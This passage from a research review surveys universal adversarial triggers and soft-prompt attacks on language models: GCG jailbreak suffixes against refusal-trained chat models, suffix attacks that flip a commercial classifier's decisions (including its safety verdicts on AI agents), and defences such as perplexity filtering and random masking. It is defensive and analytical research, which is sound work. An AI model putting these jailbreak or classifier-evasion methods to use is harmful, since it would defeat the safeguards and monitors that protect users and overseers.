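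On RoBERTa-large, this overlap had a rank correlation of 0.50 with transfer (1 would mean that both ranked the tasks identically), compared with 0.45 for the best measure based on the prompt vectors themselves. On the large T5, the figures were 0.37 and 0.34. Su and colleagues conclude that how a prompt activates the model matters more than where its vectors lie. Their results favor that conclusion, but the difference is small and neither measure predicts transfer reliably. Overlap also only weakly distinguished projected prompts that worked from those that failed. For the MNLI projector, it averaged 57% on other inference tasks, where accuracy was high, and 53% on unrelated tasks, where accuracy was near chance.

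*SPoT* (Vu, Lester and colleagues, 2021) uses a prompt trained on one task as the starting point for training a prompt on another, with the same frozen model. On the 220-million-parameter T5, starting from a prompt trained on the eight GLUE tasks raised the average SuperGLUE score from 66.6 to 73.2, while starting from one trained on common-sense reasoning lowered it to 64.0. Vu and colleagues report a gain of 10.1 points for the GLUE prompt, but their baseline was trained for less time, and longer training alone accounts for 3.5 of those points.

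These gains show that prompts for different tasks can share useful information when the model stays the same. Because training continues on every new task, they don't show that one prompt works on every task.

### Attacks on text and attacks on vectors

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes such differences to where an attack enters the model. It argues that attacks on input data can transfer because different models learn similar responses to the same data. Attacks on a model's representations, its internal vectors, depend on that model's own coordinate system, so they should fail on other models unless the coordinate systems match. The paper puts soft prompts in the second group.

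Their mathematical argument uses two models that give identical answers to every input. The first computes a representation φ(x) and a score

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where w is a vector of output weights. The second stores the same information in different coordinates. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its output weights are Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel out, so the scores are the same. An attack that changes x therefore has exactly the same effect on both models. If an attacker instead adds a vector δ to the representation, the score changes by w · δ in the first model and by w · (Qδ) in the second.

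Suppose w is (1, 0) and a review has the representation (0.3, 0.5), which gives a score of 0.3. A positive score means a positive review. Adding δ = (−0.5, 0) lowers the score to −0.2 and flips the label. The second model swaps the two coordinates, so the representation is (0.5, 0.3), w is (0, 1), and the score is still 0.3. Adding the same δ now gives (0, 0.3), but the score stays at 0.3 because δ changes only the first coordinate, which has zero weight in the second model.

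When there are many dimensions and the rotation or reflection is random, δ will rarely align with the second model's weights. For the strongest attack of a given size, the share of the harm that transfers has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/H, where H is the number of dimensions. At 1,024 dimensions, the effect on the second model is typically about 2.5% of the original, and half the time it moves the score in the opposite direction from the one the attacker intended. Gupta and colleagues describe the size of the harm as falling exponentially with H, but by their formula it falls as 1/√H. The exponential bound applies to the probability of strong transfer.

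The proof assumes two models that give identical answers, so any input that fools one must fool the other. Real models differ in their answers as well as their coordinates, so the proof does not show that text attacks transfer between them. This difference in answers is also why AutoPrompt's prompts can fail on a new model even though they are text.

Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of the same image classifier from different random starting points. Changes to the images carried over from one copy to another, but changes to internal layers mostly did not, with the first layer a partial exception. Sharing a design and training data was not enough to align the copies' representations.

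Gupta and colleagues then attacked eight language models, divided into three groups so that models in the same group used vectors of the same size. They trained 80 vectors on one model to make it comply with harmful requests, copied them into the others in its group, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the replies. Even when the vectors worked on the source model, they had almost no effect on the others. However, success on the source model varied a lot between runs, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge limits their conclusions.

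For comparison, they cite earlier results with GCG, a text attack, rather than running one on the same eight models. They did run GCG on 16 models that can also read images, giving them only text. Each attack targeted two models, and success on the other 14 ranged from 0% to 100% for a single attack. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model. Text attacks can evidently transfer between models, but they often fail to.

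### When the coordinates match

Gupta and colleagues also tested soft prompts on closely related models, where they should transfer. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets for up to 800 steps, saving versions during training, which gave them 13 models including the original. Soft prompts trained on one version consistently worked on others, often as well as on the source.

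To compare representations, they ran 100 ordinary texts through pairs of models. The average cosine similarity between matching vectors was above 0.9 for the related versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models. A second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), was above 0.99 for the related versions but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the independent models.

The two measures differ because CKA compares the pattern of similarities among the 100 texts in one model with the pattern in the other. Rotating all of a model's vectors leaves that pattern unchanged, so two models can have a CKA near 1 even if their coordinates are unrelated. Gupta and colleagues say such attacks could work widely if large models are converging on similar representations. But if models converge only in the pattern of similarities, an attacker would still have to work out how to convert one model's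 coordinates into another's.

Su and colleagues' projector does that kind of conversion, but training it requires the target model's gradients and labelled examples. An attacker with that access could train a soft prompt on the target directly. The projector is therefore more useful for saving training time than for attacking a model whose weights are secret.

The match between two models' coordinates could also be easy to break on purpose. A model's owner could shuffle the order of its coordinates and rearrange all the weights accordingly, which would leave its answers to text unchanged. A soft prompt trained on the original model would then have its coordinates in the wrong order. Gupta and colleagues mention random permutations as a possible defence. Shuffling would not stop text triggers, and an attacker who obtained the shuffled weights could train a new soft prompt.

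Both the theory and the experiments concern attacks with a specific aim. As with text triggers, causing any error may be easier than causing a particular one. BERT-base's soft prompts clearly disrupted RoBERTa-base on the LAMA facts, though random vectors might do as much damage.

### What a universal soft prompt could do

A soft prompt can easily be universal across inputs, because training fits one set of vectors to many examples. Gupta and colleagues tested theirs on requests not used in training. The evidence on transfer across tasks comes from helpful prompts on a single model, and it supports transfer only between similar tasks. None of these studies took a harmful soft prompt trained on one classification task and tested it on another.

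The Llama results suggest that soft prompts could also work across classifiers fine-tuned from the same public model, which is close to what Xu and colleagues claim for AToP. If few-shot training changes a model as little as they assume, vectors that mislead the pre-trained model might well mislead the classifier too. Longer fine-tuning could move the coordinates further apart, and 800 steps on one model are little evidence of how much fine-tuning would stop transfer. Soft prompts fail between independently trained models unless someone trains a conversion.

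Even a soft prompt that transferred perfectly would be a poor substitute for a text trigger such as "Videos Loading Replay", because someone who posts a fake review can supply only text. To use harmful vectors, an attacker must be able to feed vectors directly into the model or persuade its owner to install a prompt file.

Text triggers are still a risk for a classifier with a soft prompt. The soft prompt is private, but the trigger enters through the public model's embedding table. If the classifier's owner used prompt tuning, the model's weights are also the same ones the attacker used to search for the trigger. NOTABLE's planted triggers worked against soft prompts, but triggers found on an unmodified model have not been tested this way.

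## Transfer tests on larger and newer language models

The classifiers AToP attacked were masked models with about 350 million parameters, each doing one task. Many applications now use a general model with billions of parameters and describe the task in an instruction, which changes what a universal trigger has to do.

An instruction such as "Is this news text about sports?" replaces both the template and the verbalizer. The owner often doesn't fine-tune the model, so the same weights can sort news in one application and screen emails in another. A trigger for a general model therefore only has to keep working when the question changes, while AToP's triggers had to keep working after fine-tuning. But many of these models are commercial and their weights are secret, so an attacker can't compute gradients on them. The attacker can instead search for a trigger on an open model and hope it transfers,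 or send the target model thousands of queries and learn from its answers.

The success of an attack is also harder to measure when a model writes text than when it predicts a label, because researchers must decide which replies count as failures. When Xu and Wang tested LinkPrompt on Llama 2, for example, they counted an irrelevant reply as a successful attack.

### The dispute over chat models

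The best-known claim of transfer concerns attacks on chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for suffixes, triggers placed after a request to make the model comply. Their search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), closely resembles AutoPrompt. The main difference is that AutoPrompt picks one position and compares replacements there, while GCG compares replacements at all positions before each swap. This small change raised the rate at which the open chat model Vicuna produced the exact target text from 25% with AutoPrompt to 88% with GCG.

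Zou and colleagues then searched for suffixes using several open models at once and tested those suffixes on commercial models. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. They suggest that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output. If so, the suffixes transferred because the models were trained on related text, which is much the same reason "nobody" transferred between SNLI classifiers.

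Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the claim in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, using 13 open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They later published the study under a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. In the first version, they ran GCG on 25 harmful requests for up to 24 hours per trigger and made three triggers for each set of source models.

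Meade and colleagues measure the share of requests that a model answers harmfully with the trigger minus the share without it, and set negative differences to zero. They subtract the second share because some models comply even without a trigger. On requests from the same collection with no trigger, Koala-7B gave harmful replies to 32%, Vicuna-7B to 8% and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to none. Meade and colleagues classified the replies with Llama-Guard, a model that detects harmful text. Zou and colleagues had relied on a check for particular strings, which Meade and colleagues call brittle.

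Meade and colleagues repeated the search on three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had used. Some triggers transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average effect was zero. For Llama 2, this means that none of the 225 attempts (nine triggers on 25 requests each) produced a harmful reply.

Searching directly on the more resistant models did not help. Triggers found on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Helpful prompts usually transfer more easily within a model family, as they did between BERT-base and BERT-large. But many of these triggers hardly worked even on the model they were found on. On the larger Llama 2, the average gain was only four percentage points, and two of the three triggers that Meade and colleagues found using both versions together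 produced no harmful replies from either. The poor transfer is partly a failure of the search, so these results can't rule out a transferable trigger.

The two studies are compatible. Zou and colleagues showed that some suffixes transfer, and Meade and colleagues reproduced part of that result, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. Meade and colleagues object to the word "universal". They call transfer inconsistent if a trigger fails on most other models, and a search unreliable if most runs don't produce a good trigger. An attacker who can make and try many triggers may need only one success, but measuring how much models have in common requires the success rate of a typical trigger.

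Six of the 13 models had preference training, which adjusts a model using comparisons between better and worse replies. These were the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models, the three families with the weakest transfer. Models trained only to imitate good replies were generally easier to attack, although OpenChat-3.5 was an exception.

Differences between developers could explain some of that, but Meade and colleagues also made a more controlled comparison by training the plain version of Llama 2 7B on replies from its chat version. The new model gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of requests on average across five test sets, about as few as the chat version. Yet GCG found effective triggers for it within the first few steps. Both models came from the same pre-trained weights, so their later training must have made much of the difference. AToP is based on the assumption that later training changes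 little, which may be reasonable for fine-tuning on 32 film reviews but is a poor assumption for a chat model.

Triggers transferred much better across inputs than across models. On four models without preference training, triggers found using 25 requests worked even better on 25 new ones. They also worked on requests about other subjects, though less well on one of the test sets. A trigger can be universal in the sense of Wallace and colleagues and still fail on a different model.

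All these chat models date from 2024 or earlier. Meade and colleagues put little weight on their tests of commercial models because a developer might have patched a model against published triggers, or might filter its inputs, without telling anyone.

### What predicts transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied why some suffixes work on requests they were not made for. They used 100 harmful requests and four open chat models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. For each request and model, they ran GCG 100 times from different random starting points, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human raters 98.65% of the time.

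Their explanation uses a "refusal direction" inside the model. Let a be the vector that one layer outputs at the end of a request. The refusal direction v is the average of a over harmful requests minus its average over harmless ones. Earlier work had found that adding v makes a model refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting it makes refusals of harmful ones rarer. For a request p and a suffix s, the push away from refusal is

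a(p) · v − a(p, s) · v

Suppose v is (1, 0), the request alone gives (3, 1), and the request with the suffix gives (1, 2). The dot product with v falls from 3 to 1, so the push is 2. The sideways shift is the part of the movement at right angles to v. Here it is 1, the change in the second coordinate.

Ball and colleagues fitted a regression for each model to predict whether a suffix would work on a request. Each figure below is the change in the log-odds of success when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages.

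| Predictor | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Alignment of the request alone with refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

A push one standard deviation larger multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9 (e^1.06) on Llama 3.2 and by about 37 on Llama 2. The push was the most important predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request mattered more. The sideways shift had a smaller effect, and its direction differed between models.

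Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained little of the variation in success, at most 4.8% in a separate regression. A suffix made for one request therefore doesn't seem to depend much on that request's subject, which fits the good transfer across inputs that Meade and colleagues found.

The push is more useful for explaining success than for predicting it, because measuring it requires running the target model on the request and suffix together, and by then one could read the reply. Ball and colleagues tested whether the push causes success by rewarding it during the search. On Llama 3.2, the best of six settings raised success from 1.4% to 2.1%, a real but small improvement on a model that remained hard to attack.

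Most of this evidence concerns transfer across inputs to one model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models only on Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder model to attack, worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. The push also predicted success on Qwen, but there were too few successes on Llama 3.2 to find any pattern. They didn't test classifiers. A film-review classifier has no refusals, so some other direction in its vectors, such as one between "good" and "bad", would have to play the same part.

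### Triggers that lower stated confidence

Some applications ask a model how sure it is of an answer and pass doubtful cases to a person. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) looked for ways to lower the confidence a model states, such as the 80% in "B, 80%". They mainly targeted Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with further checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions came from MedMCQA (medicine), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning).

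The ConfidenceTriggers method builds a single word sequence to use with many questions, and it needs only the model's replies. A genetic algorithm starts from random sequences, recombines the ones that lower average confidence most, and replaces some of their words at random. To avoid a trigger that works with only one wording of the task, the method averages the loss over four ways of requesting confidence, such as requesting just an answer and a percentage, or a percentage at every step of the reasoning. The search therefore aims for triggers that are universal across both inputs and prompts. AToP's search tried to do something similar by hiding words in different parts of a passage.

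Without gradients, the search needs many queries. Obadinma and Zhu give the number of model calls as approximately

Z · S + G · ξ · Z · α + α · Z · S

where Z is the number of ways of asking, α the number of candidate triggers, G the number of rounds, ξ the number of questions per test within a round, and S the number used to measure confidence at the start and the end. With four ways of asking, 20 candidates, ten rounds, ten questions per test and S = 50, for example, the terms are 200, 8,000 and 4,000, so the search takes about 12,200 calls. The attacker pays this once and can then reuse the trigger.

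Obadinma and Zhu report that their attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30% and changed up to 100% of answers that had been correct. These maximums cover all of their attacks, including typing errors and synonyms fitted to one question at a time, so they are not success rates for a universal trigger.

These triggers also differ from AToP's in their starting words and their placement. The search draws its starting words from a list of about 2,000 related to uncertainty, so a model that becomes less confident may be responding sensibly to what the words mean. A suitable baseline would be random words from the same list, since random words from the whole vocabulary would make the search look better than it is. The trigger goes into the system prompt, which the application's owner writes, so someone who can only submit a question or a review can't put it there.

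### One suffix for many decisions

FlipJev, the attack by Liu and colleagues, is much closer to the original claim. It targets Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that makes decisions without writing text. A developer sends Jev a question and, in a separate field, the content to judge. Jev returns a probability for each possible answer. The attacker can add up to 32 tokens at the end of the content but can't change the question or see Jev's weights.

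Liu and colleagues used stricter rules than most trigger studies to keep the right answer unchanged. For each task, they barred words that name its subject, so a suffix for the question about sports news can't contain "team" or "league". They also left film reviews out of their totals, because added text can change a review's sentiment. (On IMDB, a universal suffix changed the answer for 13 of 30 new reviews.)

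The search changes words at random and keeps the versions that most raise the probability of a wrong "no". To find a universal suffix, it averages this probability over ten documents. Liu and colleagues then tested the suffix on up to 30 new documents from the same dataset, asking Jev about each one ten times because its probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. A document counted as flipped if most of the ten answers were wrong. They used only documents for which Jev had correctly answered "yes" with at least 80% probability.

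The table gives the percentage of answers flipped. The fourth column covers separate searches on 20 individual documents, and the last covers one suffix applied to new documents.

| Dataset | Subject of the question | Average length in tokens | Search per document | One suffix per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC questions | people | 15 | 65 | 57 |
| AG News | sports | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| DBpedia entries | companies | 66 | 5 | 63 |
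| Yahoo Answers | sports | 86 | 45 | 33 |
| Patent abstracts | chemistry or metallurgy | 109 | 30 | 67 |
| Research abstracts | computer science | 261 | 40 | 10 |
| 20 Newsgroups | space | 283 | 55 | 42 |
| Court decisions | torture or degrading treatment | 2,163 | 15 | 57 |
| Full research papers | computer science | 2,831 | 5 | 50 |

In total, the universal suffixes flipped 114 of 264 answers (43%). No answers flipped when the documents had no suffix or only a neutral note of a few words. On these nine datasets, the starting text for the searches also flipped none.

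These controls are much stronger evidence of a specific weakness than a success rate alone. Random words changed 17.7% of correct predictions in the AToP experiments. Liu and colleagues made 1,500 random variants of a starting text for each of three emails, without using Jev's answers to guide the changes. Jev's probability of "no" never rose above 7%. The comparison slightly favors Jev because Liu and colleagues attacked only confident answers, while Xu and colleagues attacked every correct one. Still, stray words can't explain the 43%. Removing or rearranging parts of the suffixes also cut the overall share of flipped documents to 4% or less.

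One suffix for a whole dataset did better than a search on each document (43% against 32%), at least partly because the universal search had a larger query budget. A search on one document could use up to 2,000 queries, while a universal search could test 5,000 candidates on ten documents each, or up to 50,000 queries. This is still cheap, as Liu and colleagues spent $2.48 on about 47,000 queries in their email experiments, though longer documents would cost more.

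Direct instructions to give the wrong answer flipped none of 10,240 paired tests on emails, and none of the universal suffixes for the nine datasets was an instruction to output a label, so Jev was not simply following instructions. Testing with only known manual attacks would have made Jev look safe.

### From one task to another

Liu and colleagues next applied each suffix to the other eight datasets without further search. Across these 72 pairings, an average of 18% of answers flipped. Much of that came from the suffix found on full research papers, which flipped between 90% and 100% of answers on five datasets and 45% on court decisions. The average for the other 64 pairings can't be above about 13%. The typical suffix transferred only modestly, although an attacker needs only one very effective suffix.

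Measuring robustness by search can understate a model's vulnerability. The same suffix flipped at least 90% of Jev's answers on AG News and research abstracts, where the suffixes found on those datasets had flipped only 10%. Jev was evidently vulnerable on both tasks, but searching on each task's own documents had failed to find an effective suffix. An owner who ran only that search would have concluded that the classifier was fairly safe.

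Each dataset has a different question, so this tests transfer across tasks, but the wrong answer is always "no". Eight of the nine suffixes contain a word for a negative answer, and all the searches began from the same text, which had already done well on emails. The suffixes may share a general tendency to push Jev towards "no". AToP's task was harder in this respect, because its triggers had to change predictions between label words that differed from task to task. However, AToP's attacker had the pre-trained weights, while Liu and colleagues had only probabilities.

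The suffixes found on single emails flipped the answer in 31 of 33 checks when the request was a yes-or-no question, but in only one of 33 when the same request was a choice between named options. Adding a warning not to trust the content reduced the yes-or-no flips from 31 to 23. The choice format is not safe in itself, because a search aimed at it found a different trigger. But a trigger that works across subjects can fail when the developer asks the same thing in another form, much as AToP's triggers weakened when manual templates replaced null ones.

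Results also varied with the kind of text. Liu and colleagues took six suffixes, each made for one email, and tried them on 49 others. On average, the suffixes flipped the verdicts on 74% of the long, natural emails but 12% of the short, easy ones. When Jev judged whether AI agents had acted safely, universal suffixes flipped one of 30 verdicts on one benchmark and nine of 30 on another.

FlipJev thus supports universality across inputs and, less evenly, across tasks. It does not test transfer between models, since the search and all the tests use Jev. Liu and colleagues mention two concurrent studies that try attacks on Jev and other models, but those attacks edit each input separately. They also cite work in which suffixes found with gradients lowered the accuracy of open language models on several classification tasks. The weakness that Xu and colleagues described therefore extends beyond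 masked models, but these results give no reason to expect a suffix found for Jev to work on another model.

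## Why triggers work and what weakens them

A prompt-based classifier takes its label from the output vector at [MASK], so a trigger has to change that vector to change the prediction. Xu and colleagues plotted these vectors for texts with and without a trigger. The AToP trigger usually shifted them clearly, and the planted trigger "cf" shifted them further. In conventional classifiers, which use the marker token's vector, the trigger had little effect, but fine-tuning moved the vectors a long way. Xu and colleagues infer that this movement weakens triggers found on the pre-trained model.

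### Reading a two-dimensional plot

To plot the 1,024-entry vectors, Xu and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and kept the top two. Projecting points onto two axes never increases the distance between them, so a visible gap between texts with and without a trigger also exists in the full vectors. Overlap is less informative, because groups that overlap on the plot may differ in the other 1,022 directions.

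The label may also depend on a direction that the plot doesn't show. Suppose each review is a vector with three entries, the plot shows the first two, and the classifier labels a review "good" whenever the third is positive. A trigger that moves a review from (5, 2, 0.1) to (5, 2, −0.1) flips the label without moving the review's dot on the plot. A trigger that moves it to (9, −3, 0.1) moves the dot a long way but leaves the label unchanged. A better measure would be how far the trigger shifts the vector along the difference between the output embeddings of the two label words, much as Ball and colleagues measured the push away from refusal.

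The plot of conventional classifiers is harder to interpret because it includes vectors from before and after fine-tuning. PCA emphasises the largest differences, which here come from fine-tuning, so a smaller shift caused by the trigger could be hard to see. A large movement during fine-tuning also doesn't by itself make a trigger ineffective. If fine-tuning moved every vector by the same amount, texts with and without the trigger would be as far apart as before. And if the trigger hardly moved the marker's vector even before fine-tuning, the search had not met its objective and fine-tuning had little to undo.

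Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, searched for nonsense prompts that imitate the effect of natural ones, using 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. At each layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the two kinds of prompt using a few of the model's internal values. These probes were highly accurate. Surprisingly, probes trained to separate natural prompts from random ones did little better than guessing, so oddness alone may not explain the first probes' accuracy.

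They then set the most distinctive internal values to zero. If nonsense prompts worked through a separate part of the network, zeroing these values should have affected them more than natural prompts, but in most layers the effect was about the same. The models seem to represent the two kinds of prompt differently while using many of the same parts of the network to answer. However, these prompts imitate normal text, and a trigger that causes errors might behave differently.

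### Leftovers from web pages

Xu and colleagues think AToP's triggers come from badly cleaned training data. The 18 triggers they published include "yourselvesShareSkip Disable JavaScript", the opening of an HTML tag, and pieces of what look like Wikipedia's "edit" links. *The Pile* (2021) reports that the extracted text supplied by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, often includes menus and page footers. A model pre-trained on such scraps could learn misleading associations from them.

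The evidence for this account is the wording of the triggers, though some, such as "organisers Crimes Against", don't fit. Xu and Wang found "Advertisement Copy Paste" and "References Abstract PowerPoint Tables View" even when they rewarded fluency, so the web vocabulary isn't just a side effect of ignoring readability. But a search can favour menu words for other reasons. Melamed and colleagues found that their nonsense prompts used tokens that were rare in the training text, and they suggest that rare tokens stand out in a gradient search because the model is poorly trained on them. Menu text might therefore work because it is rare, regardless of its source.

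One of their models had been trained only on machine-written stories for small children. The search still found nonsense prompts for it, including one that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee". So a model can respond to nonsense without having seen web pages, although RoBERTa's strongest triggers could still come from leftover web text. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) provides some indirect support for the web explanation. Its search for nonsense that makes a model reproduce news articles sometimes found prompts containing "news" or "title". Models evidently link such words to a kind of text, but that search targeted a particular text, while AToP's only has to cause an error.

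One possible mechanism is that the words before a "Share" button are often unrelated to the words after it, so a model trained on web pages learns to give less weight to text on the other side of the button. In the AToP experiments, the trigger always stood between the review and the template, where it could separate the gap from the review. If this explanation is right, the same trigger should do much less harm at the other end of the review, away from the template, but Xu and colleagues did not test that position.

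Retraining the model on cleaner text would be the most direct test. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes C4, a large collection of web text with cleaned and uncleaned versions. The cleaning removes lines that have fewer than three words or don't end in punctuation, which would remove most menu items. Researchers could train the same masked language model separately on equal amounts of each version, search for triggers on both models, and compare each set of triggers with random words. If the web account is right, the triggers from the cleaned version should be weaker. Equally strong triggers made of different words would count against it. The cleaning also removes short documents and pages with offensive words, so a careful test would remove only menu items and similar page elements.

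Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Two cheaper tests would need no retraining:

- Researchers could draw random words from website menus and see whether they do more harm than equally rare words from elsewhere.
- They could bar web vocabulary from the search, as Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words. If the remaining triggers worked as well, the menu words would be unnecessary.

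Leftover text from web pages is still a problem for people who prepare training data. *ReScraper* (2026), a method for cleaning web pages, rates its output with instructions that reject navigation lists and login, error, and cookie messages.

### More examples and fuller templates

AToP's triggers succeeded less often when Xu and colleagues trained the classifier on more examples, but planted backdoors remained effective. Extra training probably moves the model further from the weights the attacker used to search for triggers. It may also increase the classifier's confidence in its correct answers, so that the same shift in the vector no longer changes them. A backdoor can survive both changes because its trigger moves the vector much further.

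Manual templates take less work than labelling more data, and they halved AToP's average success compared with null templates, but their protection is uneven. Xu and Wang also saw large differences between the two kinds of template on the news topics, both sets of film reviews and the hateful tweets, but little difference on fake news and fake reviews. They suggest that simple templates aren't robust enough for such difficult tasks. Yet Xu and colleagues had found their largest difference on fake reviews, 15.2% against 70.1%, so the same template can apparently protect a classifier from one set of triggers and not from another.

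### Deleting unlikely words

A trigger rarely fits the text around it, so Xu and colleagues tried deleting words that look out of place. Their filter simplifies ONION, an earlier defence against backdoors. It uses GPT-2 to calculate perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise of the words, where a word's surprise is minus the logarithm of its probability given the words before it. The filter then checks each word in four steps:

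1. It calculates the perplexity p₀ of the whole text.
2. It leaves out one word and calculates the new perplexity pᵢ.
3. It deletes the word if pᵢ is lower than p₀.
4. It passes the remaining words to the classifier.

Suppose a ten-word text has an average surprise of 4, which gives a perplexity of about 55. Removing a trigger word with a surprise of 9 lowers the average to 31/9, or about 3.4, and the perplexity to about 31, so the filter deletes the word. Removing "the", which has a surprise of 1, raises the perplexity to about 76, so the filter keeps it.

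If the other words kept their probabilities, as this example assumes, the filter would delete every word with above-average surprise, including a word such as "tedious" that decides the label. In practice, the filter is less likely to delete ordinary words because they help GPT-2 predict their neighbours. ONION itself compares p₀ − pᵢ with a threshold, which *MSDT* (2022) sets between −100 and 0. *WeDef* (2022), which uses ONION as a comparison, chooses the threshold using some labelled data set aside for this purpose. Xu and colleagues in effect fix it at zero, so their version needs no extra labels.

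Xu and Wang used a similar filter with a threshold. The next table compares the two studies' results for five-token triggers and single-token backdoors. The "before" figures for the second study are calculated from the changes it reports. LinkPrompt triggers are labelled strong or weak according to their success before filtering. All figures are percentages.

| Study | Attack | Hateful tweets, before | Hateful tweets, after | SST, before | SST, after |
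|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Planted backdoor | 99.6 | 87.9 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | AToP, all-purpose | 44.3 | 19.5 | 57.8 | 17.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | AToP, position-specific | 51.1 | 17.9 | 62.6 | 14.4 |
| Xu and Wang | AToP | 57.2 | 45.6 | 62.6 | 41.6 |
| Xu and Wang | LinkPrompt, strong | 73.0 | 45.1 | 99.8 | 46.1 |
| Xu and Wang | LinkPrompt, weak | 37.8 | 51.5 | 51.0 | 63.5 |

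In the first study, the filter removed most of AToP's success and lowered clean accuracy by 5.0 points on the tweets and 2.5 on SST. In the second, it lowered accuracy by 15.93 and 9.79 points and still left AToP with a success rate above 40% on both tasks. A stricter threshold would normally remove more of the trigger but lower accuracy further, so a difference in strictness can't easily explain why the second filter did worse on both measures. The studies also used different templates, and AToP's success rates vary widely between searches.

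The weak LinkPrompt triggers succeeded more often after filtering, probably because the filter damages the input. Given the accuracies that Xu and colleagues report for the same tasks, a 9.79-point loss of accuracy on SST would mean that the filter alone spoils about 11% of correct predictions there, and the figure for the tweets would be about 19%. If the attack success rate counts those errors as successes, and they fall only on texts the trigger had failed to flip, they could account for most of the 12.5-point gain on SST and all of the 13.7-point gain on the tweets. Removing words from a review also leaves less evidence to outweigh any trigger words that remain. Xu and Wang conclude that a perplexity filter is ineffective against their triggers, and the loss of accuracy alone would deter many builders.

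### Six chances for a single word

It seems odd that a filter for rare words should work worst on "cf", a rare word that has nothing to do with the text. Part of the reason is how Xu and colleagues score the attack. They plant six triggers and count a success if any of them changes the prediction. In a two-class task, the opposite target vectors make about three of the six produce the wrong label. If each of these survives the filter with probability s, independently of the others, the attack succeeds with probability

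1 − (1 − s)³

If an attacker can try several suitable triggers and each succeeds independently, a single trigger's chance of success, s, needs to be only about 0.51 to produce the 87.9% success rate on the tweets, and 0.41 to produce the 79.7% on SST. The filter could therefore be deleting about half of the triggers or more and still look almost useless. Real triggers are unlikely to be independent, though, because an untidy tweet may hide all of them equally well.

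*BadPre* (2021), which also planted backdoors in pre-trained models, found that ONION identified a single trigger word precisely and restored normal accuracy. Putting two trigger words side by side defeated the filter on most texts, since it usually removed only one. AToP's phrases also contain several odd words in a row, yet Xu and colleagues' filter worked much better on them than on backdoors. This is probably because a planted trigger works as long as one copy survives, whereas a searched phrase may fail once it loses a word, as Wallace and colleagues saw with their question-answering triggers.

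### Hiding words at random

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CR-UTP*, avoid having to identify the trigger. Their defence makes many copies of a text, hides a random 70% of the words in each, classifies the copies and takes a vote. They assume that any trigger token left visible is enough to mislead the classifier. If each token has a probability p of being hidden, a trigger of r tokens disappears completely with probability pʳ, and for the vote to come out right this must exceed one half:

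p > 0.5^(1/r)

To hide every trigger token in half of the masked copies, a defence must mask 50% of the words for a one-token trigger, 71% for two tokens and 87% for five. Few classifiers can judge a review from the eighth of its words that remain at 87%. But this calculation assumes that one visible trigger token is enough to change the prediction, which may be too pessimistic for phrases that need all their tokens. With 70% of words hidden, a five-token trigger stays intact in only 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of copies.

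To keep the classifier accurate on such damaged text, Lou and colleagues add prompts found by search. A small version of GPT-2, trained with reinforcement learning, generates the prompt tokens. The reward is higher when the classifier labels masked reviews correctly and when its predictions on complete reviews match those it makes with an ordinary prompt. The final prediction is decided by a vote across the results from the best five prompts. The table gives percentages for a prompt-based classifier made from RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per class. The reviews come from SST-2, and the triggers come from the search method of Wallace and colleagues.

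| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 96.9 | 53.0 |
| Random masking | 80.8 | 79.9 | 60.2 |
| Random masking and searched prompts | 85.5 | 50.6 | 75.9 |

The attack success rate was 96.9% and accuracy was 53.0%, so it seems that the trigger pushed nearly every review towards one label and that the success rate counts only reviews with the other label. The full defence stopped about half of these attacks but lowered clean accuracy by seven points. It did better on longer reviews from Yelp, where it cut the success rate of TrojLLM, another universal attack, from 87.9% to 20.1%.

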